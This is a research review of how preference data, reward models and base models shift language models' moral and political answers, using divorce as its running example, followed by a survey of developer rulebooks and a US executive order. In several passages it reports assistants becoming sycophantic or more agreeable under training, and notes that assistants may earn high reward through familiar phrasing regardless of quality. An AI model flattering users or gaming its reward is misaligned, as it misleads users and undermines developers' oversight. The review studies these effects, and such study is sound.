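A small experiment tested whether raters' national views carry over to a model, using Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The researchers used DPO to train four copies of the model, one each on ratings from Americans, Britons, Chileans and Mexicans, with about 600 pairs per country. They used only conversations on neutral subjects, then asked the models questions from GlobalOpinionQA. If the views carried over, each model should have come closest to the opinions of its own raters' country.

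The American, British, Chilean and Mexican models did not consistently resemble opinion in their own countries more than opinion in the other three. All four resembled American and British opinion most, with a similarity of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The American model's similarity to its own country was 0.022 higher than its average similarity to the others, and the British model's was 0.021 higher. The Chilean and Mexican models were less similar to their own countries than to the others. None of these four differences was statistically reliable. The American and British models differed slightly in style. For example, the American model used more colons and the British one more question marks.

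This is weak evidence that raters' national opinions don't carry over to the model. The model was tiny, and small models' answers to multiple-choice questions often depend more on the option letters than on the content. Six hundred pairs is also very few. Most importantly, the experiment tested whether ratings of neutral conversations can transmit opinions on unrelated subjects, not what happens when Americans or Chileans rate replies about divorce, where their choices could express their views directly.

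### Do ratings express moral views at all?

Even a rating of a reply about divorce may not reveal what the rater thinks of divorce. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect any stable preference. They cite decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Other survey respondents form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

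The researchers looked for the same behaviour in PRISM by finding cases where one person had rated very similar exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 comparisons, or about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent in 56% of their comparisons. These figures give very different impressions of how common inconsistency is, though both could be right if a few consistent raters supplied many of the comparisons.

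In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person gave the same friendly answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 once and a 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater saw the reply as balanced when giving it the 87 and evasive when giving it the 54. A rater could score a reply that takes no side on divorce inconsistently for the same reason.

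The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the category, but this is partly because they used the content to decide between the two categories. A greeting, unlike a controversial question, offers little to have a preference about. The 44 cases also do not show how common either problem is among all ratings, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

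A second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are, is a better test of the effect of wording. It includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. In 281 comparisons of the same person's scores for both prompts in a pair, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

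How much such ratings affect a trained model depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that calls divorce acceptable and 40% prefer one that calls it unacceptable. If 30% of each group chose at random instead, the overall split would fall from 60/40 to 57/43. With β at 0.1 and a model that starts evenly divided, ideal preference tuning would still produce "acceptable" 94% of the time, compared with 98% without the random choices. Random ratings therefore do little to reduce the amplification of the majority view.

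Errors are more serious when they all go in the same direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 will look consistent partly because the scores have little room to differ. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve reward models.

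Their argument is strongest for contested and unfamiliar questions. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another. Annotators usually judge a paragraph of advice about divorce, not divorce itself. Many people have firm views on divorce, which may be more stable than their opinion of a chatbot's greeting, but their view of how evasive, kind or useful the advice is may well change from one day to the next.

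### Tracing a change to particular examples

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, also compare the two training stages. They trained four older models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH data. In SFT, the models imitated the chosen replies. Separate copies then went through PPO or DPO on the same data. Using the same data for both stages avoids a complication in *Value Drifts*, which used different datasets for SFT and preference tuning.

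One test gave the models 983 short descriptions of actions that the benchmark labels as morally wrong and asked whether each was against human morality. Before alignment training, the models missed 56.8% of them. The share missed fell at both stages of training, to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Another test asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about groups of people. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, and most of the increase came from SFT.

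A greater tendency to say "yes" could explain why the models scored better at recognising wrong actions and also became more willing to endorse stereotypes. "Yes" was always the correct answer in the moral test, and it always meant agreeing with the stereotype in the other. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users. The moral test included no harmless actions, so it can't distinguish better moral judgement from a habit of agreeing.

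Their results on toxic language show more clearly why SFT and preference tuning can have different effects. An automatic classifier gave the chosen replies an average toxicity of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. In SFT, the models imitated the chosen replies, including the toxic ones, and became slightly more toxic. Preference tuning with PPO or DPO used the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, and toxicity then fell. These changes were small and may be due to chance, but the same logic applies to moral stances. SFT passes on whatever stance the chosen replies take, even if the rejected replies take it too, while preference tuning depends on a difference between them.

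Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to a result. The most reliable method would be to remove each example, retrain the model and compare, but this is impractical for 100,000 examples. They instead adapted influence functions, which estimate how a model's performance on a test question would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Each example gets a score whose sign shows the direction of its effect and whose size shows the strength. Adding up the scores gives an estimate for the whole dataset.

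The researchers calculated such scores separately for SFT, for the reward model used in PPO, and for DPO. They propose using the scores to identify influential examples and remove harmful ones from a dataset. The scores are approximations, and the tests covered toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy, not contested moral positions. But the same method could estimate which conversations in WildChat made a model more likely to say that divorce is a personal decision. It could also show whether those conversations were about marriage or were refusals on other subjects.

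### How far preference data explain the shifts

For models trained on public datasets, there is only limited evidence that an assistant's moral leanings come from the people who rated its replies. Most pairs of replies in those datasets offer no choice between moral positions, and the largest changes that *Value Drifts* found outside its synthetic test came from SFT. Durmus and colleagues also found that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions a model's answers resembled.

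But raters may still have influenced these models indirectly. The example replies in WildChat and Alpaca came from OpenAI models that had already gone through alignment training. If GPT-3.5 learned to decline moral questions because its raters preferred cautious replies, then Llama and Qwen picked up that preference through SFT on GPT-3.5's replies. GPT-3.5 may equally have learned to decline them from example replies that OpenAI's staff or contractors wrote. Experiments that train other models on its replies can't distinguish between these explanations.

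The results may also differ for commercial assistants, whose developers rarely publish their preference data. A company that wants its assistant to handle divorce, abortion or religion in a particular way can collect pairs of replies that differ on that point. The synthetic test suggests that fewer than a thousand pairs on a topic could change a model's stance by dozens of percentage points.

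## Do the shifts come from the reward model?

A reward model can change an assistant's moral answers in ways that the preference data alone wouldn't. For this to happen, the reward model must score some opinions higher than others, its scores must differ from those the raters' choices support, and the assistant must pick up the difference during tuning. Reward models clearly score some opinions higher than others, partly because of the language models they are built on. Researchers know much less about how far assistants pick up these leanings in ordinary training.

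A separate reward model also can't explain every shift. Ryan and colleagues compared four assistants with their base models, and all four had shifted in the same direction. Only Llama 2 Chat and Starling were tuned with a reward model. Tülu 2 and Zephyr were tuned with DPO instead.

### Which opinions do reward models favour?

A reward model scores replies but doesn't write them, so its preferences show only in which answers it scores higher. Elle turned these scores into answer distributions for seven public reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project. On the divorce question, for instance, scores of 1 for "acceptable", 0 for "unacceptable" and 1.5 for "not a moral issue" have exponentials of 2.72, 1 and 4.48. Dividing each exponential by their total gives shares of 33%, 12% and 55%.

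Elle compared these distributions with the answers of 60 American demographic groups to 493 Pew questions, then ranked the groups by how closely each reward model matched them. The seven rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. But the rankings were much less consistent for education (0.42) than for income (0.91) or party (0.83), so the finding about schooling is less secure than readers might infer from the overall average.

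Similarity to people in general depended mostly on the choice of reward model. On PRISM, similarity to all respondents ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two Pythia models. Some of this variation may come from the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the divorce example leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged but raises the share of "not a moral issue" from 55% to 71%.

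Reward models do score on very different scales. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used reward models to score pairs of sentences about people in various occupations that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average gap between the two versions was 0.002 points for ArmoRM and 27 points for Eurus. Elle's formula would convert ArmoRM's gap into an almost even distribution and Eurus's into one with nearly all the probability on one answer. An almost even distribution automatically resembles the groups whose members disagree most, which could explain some of the agreement among Elle's seven rankings.

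The match with less-educated Southerners is also odd because finished assistants in earlier research resembled liberals with higher incomes. Either the reward model's scores for survey answers don't carry over to assistants, or survey questions are a poor way to find out what a reward model favours. Ryan and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because they consider reward models badly suited to multiple-choice questions, which have very short replies.

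Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding text about a demographic group to the prompt. One version gave a short biography, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a sample question and answer. The effects were tiny, and most reward models matched the target group better without the text. A developer therefore couldn't have made these reward models represent Nigerian views of divorce just by mentioning Nigeria. But Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond better to instructions.

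Reward models show a clearer political leaning when they score whole statements than when they score survey options. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic in a similar style. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was larger for larger models, but the three models also differed in their training data.

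The reward models' political leaning varied by topic. On LGBTQ+ rights, the reported topic closest to divorce, left-leaning statements scored about 0.5 points higher than right-leaning ones across the three models. On taxation, right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher. A single measure of a reward model's political leaning would therefore be a poor guide to how it scores replies about marriage.

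Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method used neither survey options nor generated statements. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for reward models built from Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built from Gemma. A small Gemma reward model scored variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest. Slurs and words for violence scored lowest, along with a few unexpected words such as "pathologist".

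The researchers also found that reward models gave low scores to references to gay people, Black people and Jews. They suggest that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If a group's name appears mostly in hateful replies, and annotators reject those replies, a reward model can learn to give the name itself a low score. Similarly, a reply that explains why some believers regard divorce as a sin could score lower because of the word "sin", even if annotators would have found the explanation fair. The researchers didn't test such replies.

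Reward models with better benchmark scores don't reliably have fewer such problems. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, including some tuned with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as rewards. Among the 24 with published scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, models with higher scores tended to be better at recognising safe and morally acceptable replies (a rank correlation of 0.80) and at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not gender (−0.37, which could be chance). Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

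An average can hide such leanings. Skywork 8B, a popular reward model, looked almost neutral across all the stereotypes because it favoured those about gender and occupation and disfavoured those about race and religion. A reward model could likewise look neutral on family questions overall if it favoured a permissive view of divorce and a strict view of another family issue.

The wording of the prompt also affects reward models' scores. In one test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired a morally acceptable action with an unacceptable one. The largest model they studied in depth, with 70 billion parameters, scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of pairs. The figure rose to 99.6% when the prompt stated what kind of action to look for, so the low score came from the prompt's format rather than a serious moral failing.

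### Do the scores depart from the preference data?

A reward model's leaning may simply reflect its raters' choices. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compares a small OpenAssistant reward model's scores with the human choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains 160,800 pairs of replies, before and after the model was trained on that dataset. The scores matched the human choice in 57% of pairs before training and 74% after. In the remaining 26%, the trained model gave the higher score to the reply that the human had rejected. In about 8% of all pairs, the model's scores matched the human choice before training but not after.

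These figures make the reward model look worse than it is. A reward model gives each reply one score, so it can't agree with two raters who make opposite choices. If 74% of raters preferred one reply and 26% the other, even a perfect reward model would contradict 26% of their choices. Some choices may also be careless. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies independently. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that choice both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both times. The researchers conclude that noisy labels cause some of the disagreements.

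For moral answers, it matters more whether the reward model's disagreements with annotators lean in one direction. Revel and colleagues found one such bias, toward a positive tone. When they had replies reworded to sound more positive, the reward model's ranking was more likely to contradict the human choice. An upbeat reply about leaving a marriage might therefore outscore a sober one that annotators had preferred. If upbeat replies tend to be more permissive, this would favour a permissive view of divorce, as rewarding warmth can.

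A leaning can also enter earlier, when another model supplies the preferences. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 scoring criteria, such as how far a reply overstates its certainty. They defined the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on 89 of these criteria. To set the weights, they had three models rank replies according to the constitution and fitted a separate reward to each model's rankings.

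The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means changing a judgement to please the user. But when the reward was fitted to rankings by Gemma 3, a Google model, sycophancy received a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Gemma's rankings had departed from the constitution's principles, and the reward reproduced that departure. The researchers could see and correct the problem because sycophancy had its own weight. An ordinary reward model produces only a total score, so the same problem would be much harder to notice.

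The truthfulness experiments by Fulay and colleagues provide better evidence that a reward model can favor opinions its training data wasn't meant to teach. The researchers took four datasets covering everyday facts, science, Wikipedia entries and common misconceptions, and removed the few examples with political content. They then trained reward models of three sizes on each dataset to score true statements above false ones. Of the 12 resulting models, 11 gave left-leaning political statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones.

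One possible explanation is that false statements and right-leaning statements share some surface feature, such as more frequent use of "not". To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that could use only short sequences of words. It showed a similar leaning after training on the everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had generated, but not after training on the other three datasets. The researchers couldn't identify the cause for those three. A reward model may have learned during pre-training which political statements tend to appear alongside scientific facts, but they didn't test this.

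### The model underneath the reward model

Developers usually make a reward model by replacing the final layer of an existing language model with one that outputs a single number, the score, and then training the model on preference data. Anything the language model had already learned about moral words can therefore affect the scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They began with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one built from Gemma and the other from Llama. For "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama version to forms of "freedom". Across ten public reward models, those built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement and independence higher than those built from Gemma did, and ranked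 words about relationships with other people lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect approval.

The results for other moral values are harder to interpret. The Gemma group ranked words about sanctity, a value behind many religious objections to divorce, higher as answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". These reward models may score such words higher whatever the question, so the result doesn't show that they would favour a religious view of marriage.

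Public reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two of their own, one from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the other from a Gemma model with 2 billion. Both used the same 77,000 preference pairs and the same training settings. The difference between the two was greatest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. During training, the Llama reward model's scores rose for words such as "marriages" and "families", while the Gemma reward model's score rose for "choice".

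Training on a larger dataset reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but this took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The two datasets in *Value Drifts* had about 61,000 pairs each, so a reward model trained on either could easily keep some of its base model's leaning. Two other reward models still differed clearly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings.

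The same difference existed before any reward training, in both the base models and the instruction-tuned versions that the researchers started from. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that a reward model's base model family predicted its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than its benchmark rank did. These results make it hard to treat a reward model as a neutral summary of its raters' choices.

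On divorce, a preference for words about freedom might raise the score of a reply that stresses the user's right to decide, while a preference for words about relationships might raise the score of a reply about repairing the marriage. This is a guess based on Christian and colleagues' scores for single words. They didn't score paragraphs of advice, where many other features would also affect the reward.

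### Do assistants pick up the reward model's opinions?

Ryan and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preferences show up in the assistant tuned with it. They collected 554 questions from a Reddit forum, each of which could be answered with any country, such as which country has the best flag or which one people never want to visit. For each question, the Starling reward model scored the same sentence with each of 181 country names inserted. The researchers ranked the countries by score, reversed the ranking for unflattering questions, and averaged the results.

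The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched American opinion in two Gallup polls, which asked US adults how favourably they viewed 21 countries. The rank correlation was 0.926 for the 2017 poll and 0.849 for the 2023 poll. However, this comparison covers only a small set of countries that Americans hear a lot about. In the full ranking, Morocco and Slovenia were near the top, which is hard to explain as American opinion. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences in Starling's training data, so the match doesn't show that American raters passed on their views directly.

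The researchers then checked whether the Starling assistant ranked countries in the same way as the reward model. They ranked the same sentences by each language model's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. Starling's ranking had little in common with the reward model's, but was very similar to those of Mistral, its base model, and of other assistants built from Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the tuning prompts contained no such questions, so the reward model had no chance to reward one country over another.

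That explanation fits how tuning works. A reward model influences an assistant only by scoring replies to the prompts in the tuning set. If none of those prompts is about countries, any effect on answers about countries has to carry over from other subjects. Likewise, a reward model that strongly favoured one view of divorce but never scored a reply about marriage could affect answers about divorce only through carry-over from other subjects.

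But the comparison could easily miss a real effect. It shows that the finished assistant's ranking differs from the reward model's, but tuning may still have moved the two closer together. For example, if their rank correlation rose from 0.1 before tuning to 0.2 after it, the assistant would still resemble its base model far more than the reward model. A better test would compare the Starling assistant with OpenChat 3.5, the model from which its preference tuning began, to see whether tuning moved the ranking toward the reward model's. Perplexity also depends on how common a country's name is, which may hide small changes in opinion. A count of how many tuning prompts asked about countries would make the explanation more convincing.

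Gaebler and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the reward itself. With a language model's help, they wrote 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics and prepared several candidate replies to each. They then changed the weights in their reward to favour either liberal or conservative arguments. For each version of the reward, they picked the highest-scoring reply to each of 1,000 questions and fine-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS on those replies. The prompts and candidates stayed the same, so any difference between the resulting assistants had to come from the reward.

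All three models became more conservative as the weight on conservative arguments increased. The same happened on seven topics left out of the fine-tuning, including abortion, religion, and gender and sexuality. For Gemma and Qwen, the range from the most liberal to the most conservative version was at least as wide as the range across existing models.

This shows that a reward can change opinions on subjects missing from the tuning prompts. It doesn't contradict the Starling result, because the missing subject was closer to the tuning prompts here than it was for Starling. The prompts left out abortion but included many other political questions, including a group on family and social policy. Starling's opinions about countries had to carry over from more general prompts. Prompts about parenting or religion would presumably change an assistant's answer about divorce more easily than prompts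 about programming would.

The experiment also made it unusually easy for the reward to have an effect. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately varied the candidate replies, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the assistant writes its own. They then fine-tuned on selected replies instead of using reinforcement learning. Because they built the political leaning into the reward, the results don't show how much an accidental leaning would matter.

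When the researchers increased the reward for helpfulness, some models also became more liberal. The effect was clearest for Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. This suggests that an accidental leaning can matter, because a developer who only wanted more helpful answers could also change an assistant's political answers.

The base model still matters after tuning. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance honesty and kindness when, for example, a friend has baked a bad cake. They tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO and reinforcement learning in separate runs. The choice of base model affected the balance more than the dataset or the method did, and most of the change happened in the first quarter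 of training.

All the reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM. These runs ended at about the same value on one measure, how much a speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind, regardless of the starting model and dataset. The DPO runs ended further apart, with the Qwen models almost entirely on the informative side. The shared reward model may therefore have moved different assistants toward the same balance. But this was one measure among several, and the scenarios were low-stakes ones about cakes and poems, so the result is only weak evidence about moral answers.

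The same reward model might also encourage different changes in different assistants. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favour the phrasing of familiar model families, so an assistant that writes in the style of the reward model's own base model could earn high rewards regardless of the quality of its replies.

### Separating the data from the reward model

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary the preference data and the reward model's base model independently. For questions about divorce, for example, they could ask Swedish and Indian raters to judge the same pairs of replies. They would then train two reward models on each group's judgments, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical training settings. Finally, they would tune four copies of one assistant with the same prompts and method, using a different reward model for each.

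The table gives invented results. Each figure is the share of replies that treat divorce as acceptable, which was 50% before tuning.

| | Reward model built from Llama | Reward model built from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish raters | 80% | 70% |
| Indian raters | 40% | 30% |

Here, replacing Indian raters with Swedish ones raises the share by 40 points whether the reward model is built on Gemma or Llama. Replacing Gemma with Llama raises it by 10 points with either group of raters. The choice of raters would therefore have four times the effect of the choice of base model. If changing the raters made a large difference with one base model and hardly any with the other, we couldn't assess either cause alone.

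The comparison would be fair only if all four reward models used the same scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the penalty weight in preference tuning, so a reward model with larger scores would change the assistant more. Researchers could avoid this by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over a common set of replies. They would also need to train each reward model with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

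The replies in each pair would also need to differ widely in the values they express about divorce. To test Ryan and colleagues' explanation for Starling, the researchers could run the whole experiment twice, with and without questions about marriage among the tuning prompts. Repeating it with an assistant from another model family would show whether familiar phrasing affects the result. A DPO run wouldn't separate the causes, because it would change the training method as well as remove the reward model.

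Nobody appears to have run this full experiment on moral questions, but some studies have done parts of it. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same data, but didn't use them to tune assistants. Murthy and colleagues tuned assistants on different datasets, but used only one reward model.

Gaebler and colleagues came closest, in an experiment on gender stereotypes. Their models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held by at least 90% women and the other by at most 10%. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. They used these labels to train ordinary reward models and to fit their own reward, the weighted sum of criteria. They then used each to select replies for fine-tuning.

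With ordinary reward models, the assistants recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the labels became more biased, and this carried over to film recommendations. With the weighted criteria, the recommendations hardly changed. So similar data can produce different assistants, depending on the reward model. The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, though, because the ordinary reward models learned from 200 cases and the weighted criteria from 100. The criteria also had no direct way to represent which gender a recommendation favoured, so they could hardly have learned the stereotype.

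In that experiment, the altered labels showed a clear preference about what the researchers measured. Ordinary preference data has a small value gap and seldom shows a clear preference about divorce. The raters' choices then teach the reward model little about the subject, so what its base model had already learned about marriage can have more influence.

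## What do developers and governments ask of assistants on contested moral questions?

Much of the shift in models' moral answers comes from data that developers didn't choose for its moral content. But developers also publish rules for how their assistants should answer. On contested questions, most developers want the assistant to describe several views and not volunteer its own, and they let businesses that build on their models change this behavior. The US government's main demand concerns political ideology in models that federal agencies buy. The rules leave much undecided about how an assistant should answer questions about divorce, and the tests developers use to check their models are mostly about politics.

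### OpenAI's Model Spec

The current version of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026 and groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't just tell people what they want to hear.

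The rule a year earlier looks stricter. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to answer moral questions by presenting laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally "without taking a stance". The assistant was still to say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. It was also to answer directly when a question had no real moral ambiguity, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

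It is unclear how far the new permission to take sides extends. Constantin doesn't separate moral questions from political ones, and the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions only that OpenAI adjusted "some behavioral defaults". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The examples from the 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced, are therefore probably still a fair guide to what the company wants.

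Applied to divorce, those examples point to different replies depending on how the user phrases the question.

| Question about divorce | Closest example in the 2025 Spec | Reply the example points to |
|---|---|---|
| Is divorce morally wrong? | Should euthanasia be legal? | Laws, norms and cultural views, with no stance |
| Do you believe divorce is wrong? | Do you believe in affirmative action? | No opinion, or a short account of both sides |
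| Is it OK that I'm getting divorced? | Is it OK to celebrate Independence Day, or to read erotica with my wife? | A warm yes |
| Is my marriage over? | A user whose feelings about a relationship have changed | Questions that help the user decide |
| You have to pick a side on divorce | A user who says they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side | The result of an imaginary coin toss |

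In the erotica example, OpenAI wants the assistant to tell the user that his habit is "perfectly okay", and it marks a reply that asks him to consider his values as judgmental. Many religious people would disagree that the habit is okay, so OpenAI treats at least one contested question of private morality as settled when a user asks about his own life. If OpenAI wants divorce handled the same way, the assistant would say yes to a woman who asks whether it is OK to leave her husband, but would describe the views of different traditions to a student who asks whether divorce is wrong.

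An assistant that followed the coin-toss example would answer a forced choice at random, and a researcher who averaged its answers would find an even split. That would be the intended behaviour, but the results would look just like those of a small model that can't follow the question.

OpenAI also asks the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The right proportions for views on divorce would be very different in Sweden and in India, and evidence can't settle a question that has no agreed correct answer. A reply that sets out moral arguments for and against divorce also leaves little room for the most common American answer, that divorce isn't a moral issue.

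An assistant that declined to discuss divorce would break OpenAI's 2025 rules. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as pursuing an agenda, because the refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. *Value Drifts* counts GPT-3.5's refusals as neutral, but they would fail OpenAI's standard.

Developers can replace the neutral default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant answers "No" when a user asks if it believes in the policy. A church could presumably likewise build an app that calls divorce a sin. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where other companies' customisations must not introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions.

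The October 2026 text has more guidance that applies to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks GPT to raise consequences the user may have overlooked and to help her reflect, but not to treat its guess about what she will decide as a decision she has already made. The text also adds guidance on using past chats and memories. Suppose GPT's memory includes the fact that the user is Catholic. It could reasonably mention annulment, but if it also became more critical of divorce, it might be telling her what she presumably wants to hear.

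OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for the model to use good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

In an earlier revision, in August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This may also affect answers to questions about divorce. For example, if a user asks why divorce always ruins children's lives, the assistant can challenge "always" without taking a position on whether divorce is wrong.

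### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, replacing a much shorter list of principles from 2023. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep moral and political disputes. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may acknowledge having one but decline to share it. That differs from the reply "I don't have any opinions", which OpenAI accepted in its 2025 example.

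Anthropic limits this reticence mainly to questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Anthropic wants Claude to say so even if some users won't like it. Businesses that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can adjust the default, for instance to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

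Anthropic's constitution relies on Claude's judgment when someone asks for its opinion on a question like divorce. Divorce fits the constitution's description of a value disagreement, which would presumably mean holding back, but it is hardly a hot-button issue in the United States, and a woman asking about her own marriage wants help rather than a balanced summary of views. Mowshowitz describes this reliance on judgment as the main difference between the companies, since OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue.

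According to Google's public overview of its Gemini app, Gemini should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user requests a particular one. A user who asks about divorce should therefore get several views, unless they ask for a specific one, such as a Catholic view. The rule doesn't make clear how Gemini should respond when the user asks for its own view, since that is neither a neutral request nor a request for a known perspective.

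When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. Meta's statement was more an aim than a set of rules, and an assistant could meet it by explaining both sides of the argument about divorce and then giving a verdict. Because Meta released the models' weights, developers who use them can also retrain them as they like.

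xAI, the developer of Grok, has published many of its system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. Prompts from mid-2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. For a few days in July 2025, one also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. A claim about the effects of divorce on income can be well substantiated, but that standard doesn't help with whether divorce is wrong. The brief life of the July instruction also shows how quickly a developer can change an assistant's approach without retraining it.

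### What governments require

President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, though a developer may prefer to build one model for both agencies and the public. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

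In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and purchasing, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a policy on acceptable use, documentation of the model, materials for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as information about system prompts and bias tests, but the office discourages them from demanding a model's weights.

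The order gives little direction on divorce, because its truthfulness requirement covers facts and its examples of ideology concern race and sex. If a federal employee asked an assistant about divorce and it replied that only the couple can decide, a conservative Catholic might call that an ideological judgment, while many other people would call it tact. Neither the order nor the guidance provides a way to decide between these views.

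The word "intentionally" leaves an even larger gap. *Value Drifts* shows that ordinary training data can change a model's political stances, so a developer could comply with the ban on intentional bias and still sell a model with a strong lean. But a developer that deliberately trained a model to stop favouring one side would have to explain why its corrections weren't ideological judgments themselves.

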